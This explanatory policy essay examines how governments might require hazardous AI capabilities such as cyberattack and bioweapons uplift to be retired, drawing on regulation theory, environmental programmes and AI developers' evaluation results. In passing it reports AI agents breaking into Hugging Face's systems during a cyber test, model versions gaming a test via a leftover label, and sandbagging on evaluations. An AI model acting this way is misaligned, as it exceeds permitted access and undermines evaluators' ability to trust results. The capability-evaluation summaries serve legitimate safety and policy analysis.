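# When and how governments should require hazardous AI capabilities to be retired

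## What it means to retire an AI capability

Retiring an AI capability means making something an AI system can do unavailable, with the intention that it stay unavailable. Governments might consider this for hazardous capabilities, which could cause serious harm if someone misused them or if the system acted without authorization. The usual examples are expert help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. Governments that wanted to eliminate a dangerous technology have often asked its owners to give it up, then rewarded them for doing so, and then required it. Whether that sequence suits AI depends partly on what owners would be giving up, since a capability is less straightforward to get rid of than a machine or a chemical.

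### Models, weights and capabilities

An AI model of the kind covered here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. A developer starts with random weights and adjusts them automatically, usually over months and on thousands of chips, until the model predicts text well and performs the tasks that its trainers reward. The result is in effect a file that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Many leading developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download. Customers usually deal with a system, which is the model plus the instructions, filters and tools that a company has added.

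A capability is something an AI system can do. Engineers cannot locate it by inspecting the model's file, so developers find out what a model can do by testing it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends using "red teams", testers who act as attackers, to look for dangerous capabilities. It also lists "sandbagging", a model's underperformance on these tests, among the risks. A model may therefore have capabilities that testing has not revealed.

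Model weights are harder to eliminate than machines because they are so easy to copy. A government that wants an old type of boiler gone can count the boilers, and each one scrapped leaves one fewer. But a company can destroy its model file in good faith while another copy remains in a forgotten backup or on a thief's drive. A capability can also return without any copying. Skill at breaking into software grows out of general skill with code, so a second developer that trains a strong coding model will probably produce some of that skill, whether or not it wants to, as will the first developer when it trains its next model.

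Much of the downside of retiring a hazardous capability is that the developer loses useful skills along with it. A model uses largely the same knowledge, drawn from the same weights, to find a flaw in a hospital's software whether it is helping an intruder or the hospital's own engineers. Barrett and colleagues start from the premise that the models they write about offer many beneficial capabilities along with a risk of events with profound consequences.

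### Five forms of retirement

Suppose a company sells a model that can find weaknesses in hospital networks and write the code to exploit them. Retiring that capability might mean any of five things, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. Switching off a product function. The company takes the "scan this network" tool out of its app. The model itself has not changed, and a user who puts the right questions to it in ordinary conversation may get much the same help.
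2. Cutting off access to the model. The company closes the model to every customer. The weights stay on its servers, so its own staff can still run them, an intruder can still steal them, and the company could reopen the service in an afternoon.
3. Removing the capability from the model. The company trains the finished model further so that it no longer shows any skill at intrusion, a technique known as unlearning, and goes on selling the rest (though a skill that seems gone may only be suppressed).
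4. Destroying every copy of the weights. The company deletes the file, the backups and whatever copies it gave to cloud providers or outside testers. This works only if somebody knows where all the copies are, which rules it out for a model that the public has already downloaded.
5. Prohibiting anyone from building the capability again. A legislature makes it an offence to train or offer a model that can do this, whoever the developer is. No other form reaches models that do not exist yet, and no company can bring it about alone.

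This ranking is rough. A company that uses unlearning to remove a skill from its current model but keeps the old weights on a server has arguably done less than one that shuts the model down. For an open-weight model, switching off a function or closing the developer's own service does very little, because other people are already running their own copies.

Retiring a capability is meant to be permanent, unlike suspending it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises that where an AI system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" (quoted by Barrett and colleagues). This is a suspension, because work can resume once the risks are managed. Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also suspended, not retired, when they went offline in June 2026. Developers routinely withdraw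 old models when newer or cheaper ones replace them, but this doesn't retire a capability either, since the new model can normally do everything the old one did and more.

Even a true retirement leaves things behind. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that people who govern AI treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown and overlook what outlasts the system: workflows built around it, records full of its outputs, staff who have lost the skill it replaced, and harm for which nobody has taken responsibility. One of the paper's two cases is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it marked down women. A reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. In the other case, which is better documented, a Dutch tax agency's fraud-detection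 algorithm contributed to false accusations against about 26,000 families, by a parliamentary committee's count. Government reports of 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

Both of these were biased decision systems without dangerous skills, so the comparison only partly applies. After a hazardous capability is retired, the remaining danger is probably in attack code the model has already written, or in saved answers that somebody could use to train another model.

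### From asking to requiring

The five forms describe how much of a capability ends, and the three stages describe how much pressure is used to end it. In the voluntary stage, developers limit or give up a capability without payment or legal duty. In the incentive stage, a payment, privilege, price or liability rule makes retirement cheaper than continued use, but the owner still chooses. In the mandate stage, the owner has a legal duty to retire the capability, backed by penalties or by the state's power to act itself. The form doesn't depend on the stage, so a developer might voluntarily delete every copy of a model's weights, while a government might use its full legal force to have only one function switched off.

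The idea of moving through stages like these draws heavily on the theory of responsive regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed an enforcement pyramid to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough. An inspector who finds a breach first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, a warning letter follows, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence, and at the peak the permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most enforcement should happen there. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, says explicitly that a regulator should move back down the pyramid once the firm reforms.

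That pyramid deals with a single firm that is breaking an existing rule. Ayres and Braithwaite drew another for whole industries, which is a closer precedent for the sequence from voluntary effort to mandate. The state first lets the industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this, the state has firms write their own rules, which it then approves and enforces. The next step is ordinary government rules with discretion over punishment, and the last is rules under which punishment is automatic. The steps can vary, and Braithwaite sketches a version for pollution that runs from market prices through self-regulation and a carbon tax to a regime under which a power plant can lose its licence.

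The carbon tax in that example is an incentive, but incentives in general do not fit easily into the theory of responsive regulation. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued that punishment is more useful in regulation than reward, and that rewards in the middle of the pyramid create moral hazard. For example, a developer that expects to be paid for retiring a capability has a reason to keep it until the offer arrives. A tax or a liability rule does not create this problem. The three-stage sequence therefore takes its general shape from responsive regulation, but a middle stage built on payments needs a separate justification.

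### Why persuasion comes first, and what it rests on

Persuasion costs less than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. They also thought that punishing first does damage. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing and observing managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that they often, though by no means always, did costly things because they thought them right, even when there was almost no legal risk in not doing them. Such people feel insulted when an official treats them as cheats, and they stop cooperating. Firms start looking for loopholes, and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them.

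Two further points in the book bear directly on AI, although it was written with other industries in mind. Where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, regulators have to rely on persuasion. People also tell inspectors who are friendly and try to persuade them things they would not tell inspectors who act like police. This matters for AI because a government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do depends heavily on the people who built it.

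Persuasion without a threat of punishment fails, however, against a firm that complies only when it is in its interest. The political scientist John Scholz made this argument using game theory. He treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both refuse than if both cooperate. If the same regulator and firm meet repeatedly, a good strategy for the regulator is tit-for-tat, in which it cooperates at first, punishes the firm for cheating, and forgives it when it returns to compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his time in the American price-control office during the Second World War. He thought about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey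 as long as the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one official's impressions and too rough to rely on exactly, but it is plausible that a large group of firms decides whether to comply by watching what happens to the cheats.

Severity alone does not make a threat credible. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public would find the penalty absurd for most offences, and the stations know this. The regulator therefore needs intermediate steps. Ayres and Braithwaite claim that, with those steps in place, a more severe final sanction leads to more regulation through cooperation. Their evidence is a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. The study could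 not show whether those agencies achieved their aims better than others, so the evidence is only suggestive and the claim remains a theory. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted the law to cap the severity of sanctions and preserve appeals to independent courts.

AI companies today work mostly near the base of the regulatory pyramid. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, gives three examples of self-regulation: the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the companies' own scaling policies and the commitments that developers made to the White House in 2023. Only reputation, contracts and pressure between companies enforce them. The paper rates self-regulation the weakest of the four governance scenarios it compares. It finds one advantage, in keeping a model's written-out reasoning open to monitoring, but three of the measures it examines cannot work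 without a trusted outside body to verify companies' claims. This fits a part of responsive regulation that often gets less attention than the pyramid. The *Responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website puts third parties at the heart of the theory, on the ground that money will otherwise capture and corrupt the regulator.

### When to move up, and when to skip a stage

A government that adopts the sequence has to decide when a stage has failed. Firms often prefer to wait. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which rational firms put off complying even when compliance would cost them little, because negotiation postpones the expense and may win concessions. Delay stops benefiting them only if holding out brings heavier penalties. A voluntary stage with no end date therefore benefits a reluctant developer.

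The right response also depends on why the failure occurred. Braithwaite distinguishes managers who calculate that breaking the rule is to their advantage from managers who lack the competence to comply. Rising penalties may work on the first group but will not work on the second, so the state has to remove the activity from the second group's control. An AI developer that sincerely wants to remove a capability from its model but does not know how belongs to the second group.

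The other decision is whether to start at the lowest level of enforcement. Braithwaite holds that a regulator should start with dialogue unless it has compelling reasons not to, even when the operator of a nuclear power plant has flouted safety duties and put thousands of lives at risk. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that it may be right to go straight to the higher levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. They would also skip steps where research shows that the firms causing a problem tend to ignore advice.

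The two positions are closer than they look, since a possible catastrophe could reasonably count as a compelling reason. I think the practical difference between cases is whether the regulator gets another chance to act.

The case for starting with persuasion is much stronger while a model's weights are only on the developer's own servers, because the regulator can still take tougher action later. A nuclear inspector can likewise close a plant if persuasion fails. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a calculating firm that the regulator will meet only once, because such a firm will cheat every time. Publishing a model's weights, or losing them to a thief, creates a similar problem because no later penalty can bring the copies back.

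Skipping the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid also carries a risk. Baldwin and Black point out that moving back down is hard, because harsh sanctions can damage the relationships that gentler methods depend on. If a government starts with an order, developers may tell it less about their next model.

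## Deciding which capability to retire

Whichever stage a government starts from, it first needs to define the capability in writing, so that developers know exactly what they have to give up. A good definition lets a developer and an inspector agree on whether the rule covers a model and, later, on whether the capability is gone. "Dangerous hacking ability" would fail both tests, because nearly every model that writes code has some hacking ability.

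### Three ways to draw the boundary

A rule can define its target by use, for example by forbidding attacks on a network without the owner's permission. Such a rule allows lawful security work and applies whichever model the attacker uses. But the capability stays in place, and a developer trying to enforce the rule often cannot tell an intruder's request from the network owner's. Developers therefore rely on proxies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, any customer may use the model to look for weaknesses in source code, which is what programmers write. Filters block the same search in compiled programs, which are what machines run, because attackers do that more often. But an attacker can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can. A ban on uses also does little about a model that breaks into a system without a user asking it to.

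Defining the target by measured capability avoids these problems. The rule then covers any model that can do a specified task in a specified test, regardless of who built it, for what purpose, or whether they sought that skill. For example, Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity. But the model wrote full working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 131 of 250 attempts when tested on flaws in the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. The earlier Opus 4.8 did so in 22 attempts.

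Companies already set thresholds of this kind. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found them in the safety policies of nine of twelve companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Testing is the weak point because it can miss a capability altogether. An inspector can also do little with a vague threshold, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that the companies' thresholds were not always well defined.

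A rule is simplest to apply when it names a model or covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Until the order was revoked in January 2025, developers above that threshold had to notify the government of their training plans and disclose their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities.

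Computation has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before there is a model to test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested it as a first way to identify models that could turn out to be dangerous. They warned that better data and algorithms can substitute for computation, and conceded that their definition of such models was too imprecise for regulatory use. They left out narrow models, such as a system that searches for toxic compounds, which they thought more targeted rules should cover. A computation threshold would probably miss many of these narrow models too.

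An order that names a model is precise but easy to get around. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both covered in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, are one model with different restrictions, so an order naming only one could leave the same weights in service under the other name. It also wouldn't apply to models released later.

A good definition probably needs all of these. The amount of computation can determine who has to test, the measured capability can determine what must be retired, and the permitted uses can define the exceptions. Naming a model makes most sense in an emergency order that has to take effect the same day.

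### Establishing that a capability is hazardous

Developers usually begin with a threat model, a plausible route from something a model can do to catastrophic harm. They set a threshold at the point where the model would make a serious difference, then choose tests that stand in for the hard steps on that route. They often use human experts' scores as the pass mark. Staff then judge the results as a whole, since no single score is decisive.

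Refusals make a model's capabilities harder to measure. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its model GPT-6 Astra 60 questions about the unwritten know-how involved in making a biological threat. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the experts' 80 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a score of 90 per cent, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. The model's real skill presumably lies between the two, so whether it outperforms the experts on this test depends on how one treats refusals. For its more serious biological threshold, OpenAI reports results from a version of the model trained not to refuse.

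Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding test partly because some interim versions of the model inferred the expected number of correct answers from a label left in the test software. Even a sound test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, as OpenAI acknowledges, because better prompting or more time might improve the result.

### Tests of cyberattack

"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it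 could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

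OpenAI's own specialists also set Astra to attack real software, and were not allowed to give it ideas. It had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The specialists then realised that the browser build lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

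Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

This is a problem for a threshold that depends on hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also describes success against only one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many". Erring on the side of caution made sense when the consequence was stronger safeguards, but a government that used the same wording in a ban would have to specify how many systems are enough and which defences they must have.

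The UK government's AI Security Institute tests something closer to a complete attack. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Neither model completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The averages matter as much as the completions because a human attacker could take over where the model got stuck. These results predate Astra and Mythos 5, so they are best read as a minimum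 for what the strongest models can now do.

### Tests of biological weapons skill

Anthropic defines two levels of AI capability related to chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use a known type of weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. A model at CB-2 can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

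Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be sure. The model scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a virus, where the company considers scores above 0.80 notable. On virology questions, some with images, it scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.22. In a third test, it tried to design DNA fragments that evade the checks gene-synthesis companies run on their orders. Its designs evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, but the lower of the test's two thresholds for concern required all 10.

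Anthropic tests for CB-2 using harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. One test was to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Opus 5 beat the top-quartile mark among 57 human specialists. Anthropic still decided that the model fell short of CB-2, partly because of a longer exercise in which it had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Short tests had shown little difference between the two models.

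Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 line, but called this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticizes the finding for relying heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons, and Anthropic for disclosing no third-party check.

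The wording of the threshold has also changed. Until May 2026, it described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the new version a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds like a higher bar than assisting a team. A company can revise its voluntary policy when it likes, so a legal duty to retire a capability needs a definition that the developer cannot rewrite.

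### From test scores to harm

A high score shows that a model can do a task under test conditions. Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, can do the steps the model cannot, and can get past the defences.

In biology many of those steps are manual. A randomized trial reported in 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices in a biology laboratory, and found no significant effect. This is more relevant to added risk than any exam score, because the trial measured what people achieved with the help. But it does not prove safety, since a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect and the models are now more than a year old. It is also weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert teams. OpenAI likewise suspects that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. It treats Astra as able to help them as a precaution, and accepts that further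 laboratory studies may change its mind.

The gap is narrower for cyberattacks, because an exploit that works in a laboratory on a browser's official release will probably work on other computers running that release. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But an attacker usually has to avoid detection too, and Astra was barely better at this than its predecessor, succeeding in 52 per cent of attempts compared with 51 per cent.

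### Whether retirement is the right remedy

Even when a capability's hazard is well established, governments may have better options than retiring it. The choice depends on what the capability adds to what attackers already have, what defenders would lose, whether a safer substitute exists, and who relies on the capability.

Added risk depends on the baseline, and companies choose different ones. Extracts collected by METR show that OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. These baselines measure what AI as a whole has contributed. A government considering retirement instead needs to know what attackers could still do if the capability were retired now. They would still have search engines, rival models and open-weight models, which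 tend to catch up after a delay.

It makes more sense for a government to ask what would change if every developer within the law's reach gave up the capability than to apply this comparison to one model at a time. A single model may add very little, as critics of the action against Fable 5 argued. A government that tested each model separately might never retire anything, because each developer could point to the others.

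The other questions depend partly on timing. Defenders lose less if they can already get the same protection from a tool that is harder to misuse. Organisations grow more dependent on a system as they build their work around it, so a capability is easier to retire before it has many users. This dependence is also one source of the leftovers that Frimpong describes. Weighing these losses against the possible harm is part of deciding whether to compel retirement.

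### An example: finding and exploiting software flaws

Suppose a government wants to deal with the skill that Astra showed against browsers and operating systems. It might define this skill as the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used, fully defended software and turn them into working exploits without human guidance. The definition would also need a success rate, a set of unpublished targets that no model could have memorised, and a requirement to test with safeguards off.

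The capability clearly adds something, since Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as its predecessor. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 has it too, and produced working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts in the Firefox test. Retiring the capability in Astra alone would leave attackers at least one other model to try to misuse or steal.

Defenders would lose a good deal if this capability were retired. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Maintainers of widely used software need this kind of help, and so, indirectly, does everyone who runs it.

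A model that finds flaws but exploits them badly might be a partial substitute. Anthropic tested its models on about 830 entry points into open-source software. Opus 5 made some progress on 79 per cent and Mythos 5 on 80 per cent, but Opus 5 took full control in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic engineered this difference, so a developer may not be able to reproduce it on demand. Such a model would also be of limited use to penetration testers, who need working exploits to break into the systems of the companies that hire them.

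Full retirement would mean removing the skill from the model's weights or destroying the weights, and forbidding other developers to build the skill again. It would protect against theft and models that act without permission, as well as malicious customers. The losses could be very large, because an effective ban on a skill that comes with coding ability might have to hold back coding models in general. Criminals and foreign states outside the law's reach could keep models that have the skill.

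Restricted access keeps the capability and limits who can use it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic blocks most offensive work by default and lifts the blocks for security professionals it has vetted. Both arrangements hinder some legitimate work and let some misuse through. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defence. In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, so other filters would have to catch the rest.

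A more basic weakness is that vetting controls only customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test, and a list of approved users would not have prevented it. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and tightening the isolation and monitoring of its models. Any limit on access has to be accompanied by restrictions like these.

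For this capability, restricted access looks better than full retirement if the developer can protect the weights from theft, the developer can control its own use of the model, and the vetting admits enough defenders to fix flaws before attackers reach them. If a developer cannot meet the first two conditions, the case for retirement is much stronger. The case is also stronger for a skill such as getting dangerous DNA past a gene-synthesis company's checks, because the people with an obvious lawful need for it are those who test the checks. A government could probably retire the skill from general-purpose models while leaving that small group with specialised tools.

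## Running the voluntary stage and judging whether it works

Once a government has defined a hazardous capability, the easiest thing it can do is ask developers to retire it. Firms sometimes agree to such requests without payment or legal obligation. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, point out that a firm can use a voluntary agreement to lighten its regulatory burden, build skills before its competitors do, and look responsible to customers. AI developers have similar motives. They sell to banks, hospitals and government agencies, which may well prefer a supplier that cooperates with security officials.

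A developer may also be concerned about legal liability. American judges can find a company negligent for leaving out a reasonable precaution even if its whole industry leaves it out, as they did in 1932 with the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue on this basis that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force.

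The motive that a government can influence most directly is the firm's fear of a law.

### How much effort a threat can buy

The standard model of this motive comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement, and if the polluter refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. Suppose the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Refusing then costs the firm 40 on average, so it will accept any voluntary measure that costs up to 40. If the chance drops to 10 per cent, it will accept only measures that cost up to 10. In general, the firm accepts when

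cost of the voluntary measure ≤ probability of the mandate × cost of the mandate.

An official faces the same uncertainty from the other side, and will settle for less when a law is unlikely. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, includes an exercise that illustrates this. Cutting pollution costs a firm 10 per unit if it chooses its own methods and 20 per unit under a law. The benefit to society of each further unit starts at 100 and declines steadily to zero. The best possible law would require a cut of 80 units. If that law has an even chance of passing, the firm would agree to cut as many as 80 units and the official would settle for as few as 20. At a 10 per cent chance, the figures drop to 16 and about 4. (The notes print different answers, but those do not follow from the exercise's own numbers.)

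An agreement can be easy to reach and still achieve very little. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely the law is to pass.

The model implies that a voluntary stage backed by a weak threat will mostly produce safeguards rather than retirement. Voluntary measures are attractive to a polluter because it can meet the goal more cheaply in its own way, but a developer that retires a capability loses roughly the same sales whether it acts voluntarily or under an order. Suppose retirement would cost a developer $1 billion and it puts the chance of an order at 5 per cent. It would spend up to $50 million on voluntary measures, which could pay for better filters and customer checks, but it would not retire the capability unless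 it thought an order almost certain or had strong reasons of its own.

Segerson and Miceli's rule also assumes that the firm cannot change the probability of a law, but in practice firms try to lower it. The lecture notes describe pre-emptive action, in which an industry takes visible steps in the hope that the government will put off legislating. An AI developer that publishes a safety policy may be doing this or may sincerely want the policy, and officials can seldom tell which from the policy alone.

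### The competitive problem

The model so far has had only one firm. When the government threatens a whole industry, each firm would prefer that the others meet the government's demand. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. Cutting 2 units costs a firm $4, but cutting 4 units costs it $16, because each additional unit is more expensive to cut. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms do not achieve this voluntarily. The firms' profits are then as follows.

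| | Firm B volunteers | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A volunteers | $96 each | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns $100, B earns $84 | $64 each, after tax |

A does better by staying out if B volunteers. Otherwise, A does better by volunteering, because cutting 4 units alone is cheaper than paying the tax. So one firm makes the whole cut and the other makes none, though the industry still meets the target. With a stricter target of 12 units, a lone volunteer would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so possibly neither firm would volunteer.

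Free-riding does more damage when the goal is to retire an AI capability than when it is to cut pollution. A polluter can make up for a rival that cuts nothing by cutting twice as much, but a developer that has already retired a capability has no more of it to retire. If one of two developers keeps selling an intrusion tool, attackers will go to that one.

Customers do the same, which makes the problem harder. Suppose two developers each earn 20 from the tool when both sell it, and either would earn 40 as the only seller. Each also expects public anger over misuse to cost it 15 for every developer still selling the tool, itself included. If both keep selling, each ends up at −10, so both would prefer that they both retire the tool and end up at 0. But if only one retires it, that developer ends up at −15 and the other makes 25. Each therefore keeps the tool, whatever it expects the other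 to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma that John Scholz saw between regulators and firms, except that here both players are firms.

A threatened law changes developers' incentives, but the threat has to be strong. Suppose the government might ban the tool for everyone unless both developers retire it, and complying with the ban would cost each of them a further 10. On these invented numbers, a developer whose rival has retired the tool will follow only if it thinks the ban is at least 71 per cent likely. Even then, a developer that expects its rival to hold out does better to hold out too. So it helps if the official gets the main developers to commit at the same time, with each promise conditional on the others, instead of collecting pledges one by one.

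### What earlier programmes achieved

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its 33/50 programme in February 1991, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies chose their own targets. EPA wrote first to the chief executives of the roughly 500 companies with the largest releases, and 64 per cent of them joined. In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) counted 1,294 participants. They were 13 per cent of eligible companies but accounted for more than 60 per cent of the releases.

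The programme appeared to be a clear success. It met its goal of a 50 per cent cut in releases in 1994, a year early. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 per cent from the 1988 level, and non-participants by 40 per cent. Of the companies whose pledges EPA could measure, 593 kept them and 186 did not.

But much of this would probably have happened anyway. EPA measured the cuts from a baseline set three years before the programme began, and GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), an audit for Congress, found that 40 per cent of the cuts reported by 1992 came before the programme. Some of the cuts were also compulsory. The solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane accounted for a fifth of the total cut between 1988 and 1996, and the United States was banning its production under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. EPA replies that the programme's other chemicals also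 met the 50 per cent goal by 1995.

The comparison between participants and non-participants is misleading too, because the companies that joined were already cutting their releases faster. EPA's figures imply that participants' releases fell by about 11 per cent a year before the programme and about 15 per cent a year during it. For non-participants the rates were about 4 and 8.5 per cent, so the decline sped up by a similar amount in both groups. The programme may have influenced companies that never joined, as EPA officials believed, but something else could also have led both groups to cut releases faster.

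More careful studies disagree with each other. *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program* looked at individual facilities whose parent companies had joined, and found that taking part did not cause the decline in their releases. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used data on individual facilities but covered 1988 to 1995, and found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. Different comparison groups might explain part of the conflict. Either way, the programme's effect was probably much smaller than the headline figure.

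A modest effect is roughly what Segerson and Miceli's model predicts, because EPA made no threat. Innes and Sam (2008) quote EPA's assurance that a company would receive "no special scrutiny" for refusing and no relief for joining. The pressure came instead from the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which had required EPA to write limits for 189 toxic air pollutants.

The chemical industry's programme did worse. American manufacturers adopted a set of safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required its members to sign up, but in the early years it did not have outsiders check compliance or punish members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms over about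 a decade and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. They concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join and benefit from the other members' reputation.

The PFOA Stewardship Program came much closer to a real retirement. PFOA is a long-lasting chemical that manufacturers used to make non-stick and stain-resistant products. In January 2006 EPA asked eight major companies to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in their products, by 95 per cent from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight joined and, according to EPA, met the goals. A 2020 rule requires companies to notify EPA and wait for its review before resuming the discontinued uses.

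This programme differed from 33/50 in several ways. Its eight companies could watch one another, and all had the same two deadlines. The legal threat was also real, because in December 2005 DuPont had agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's allegations that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks. The companies also had substitutes to sell, although one of these, GenX, turned out to be toxic as well. The AI equivalent of GenX would be a successor model with the same hazardous capability.

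### What AI companies have done

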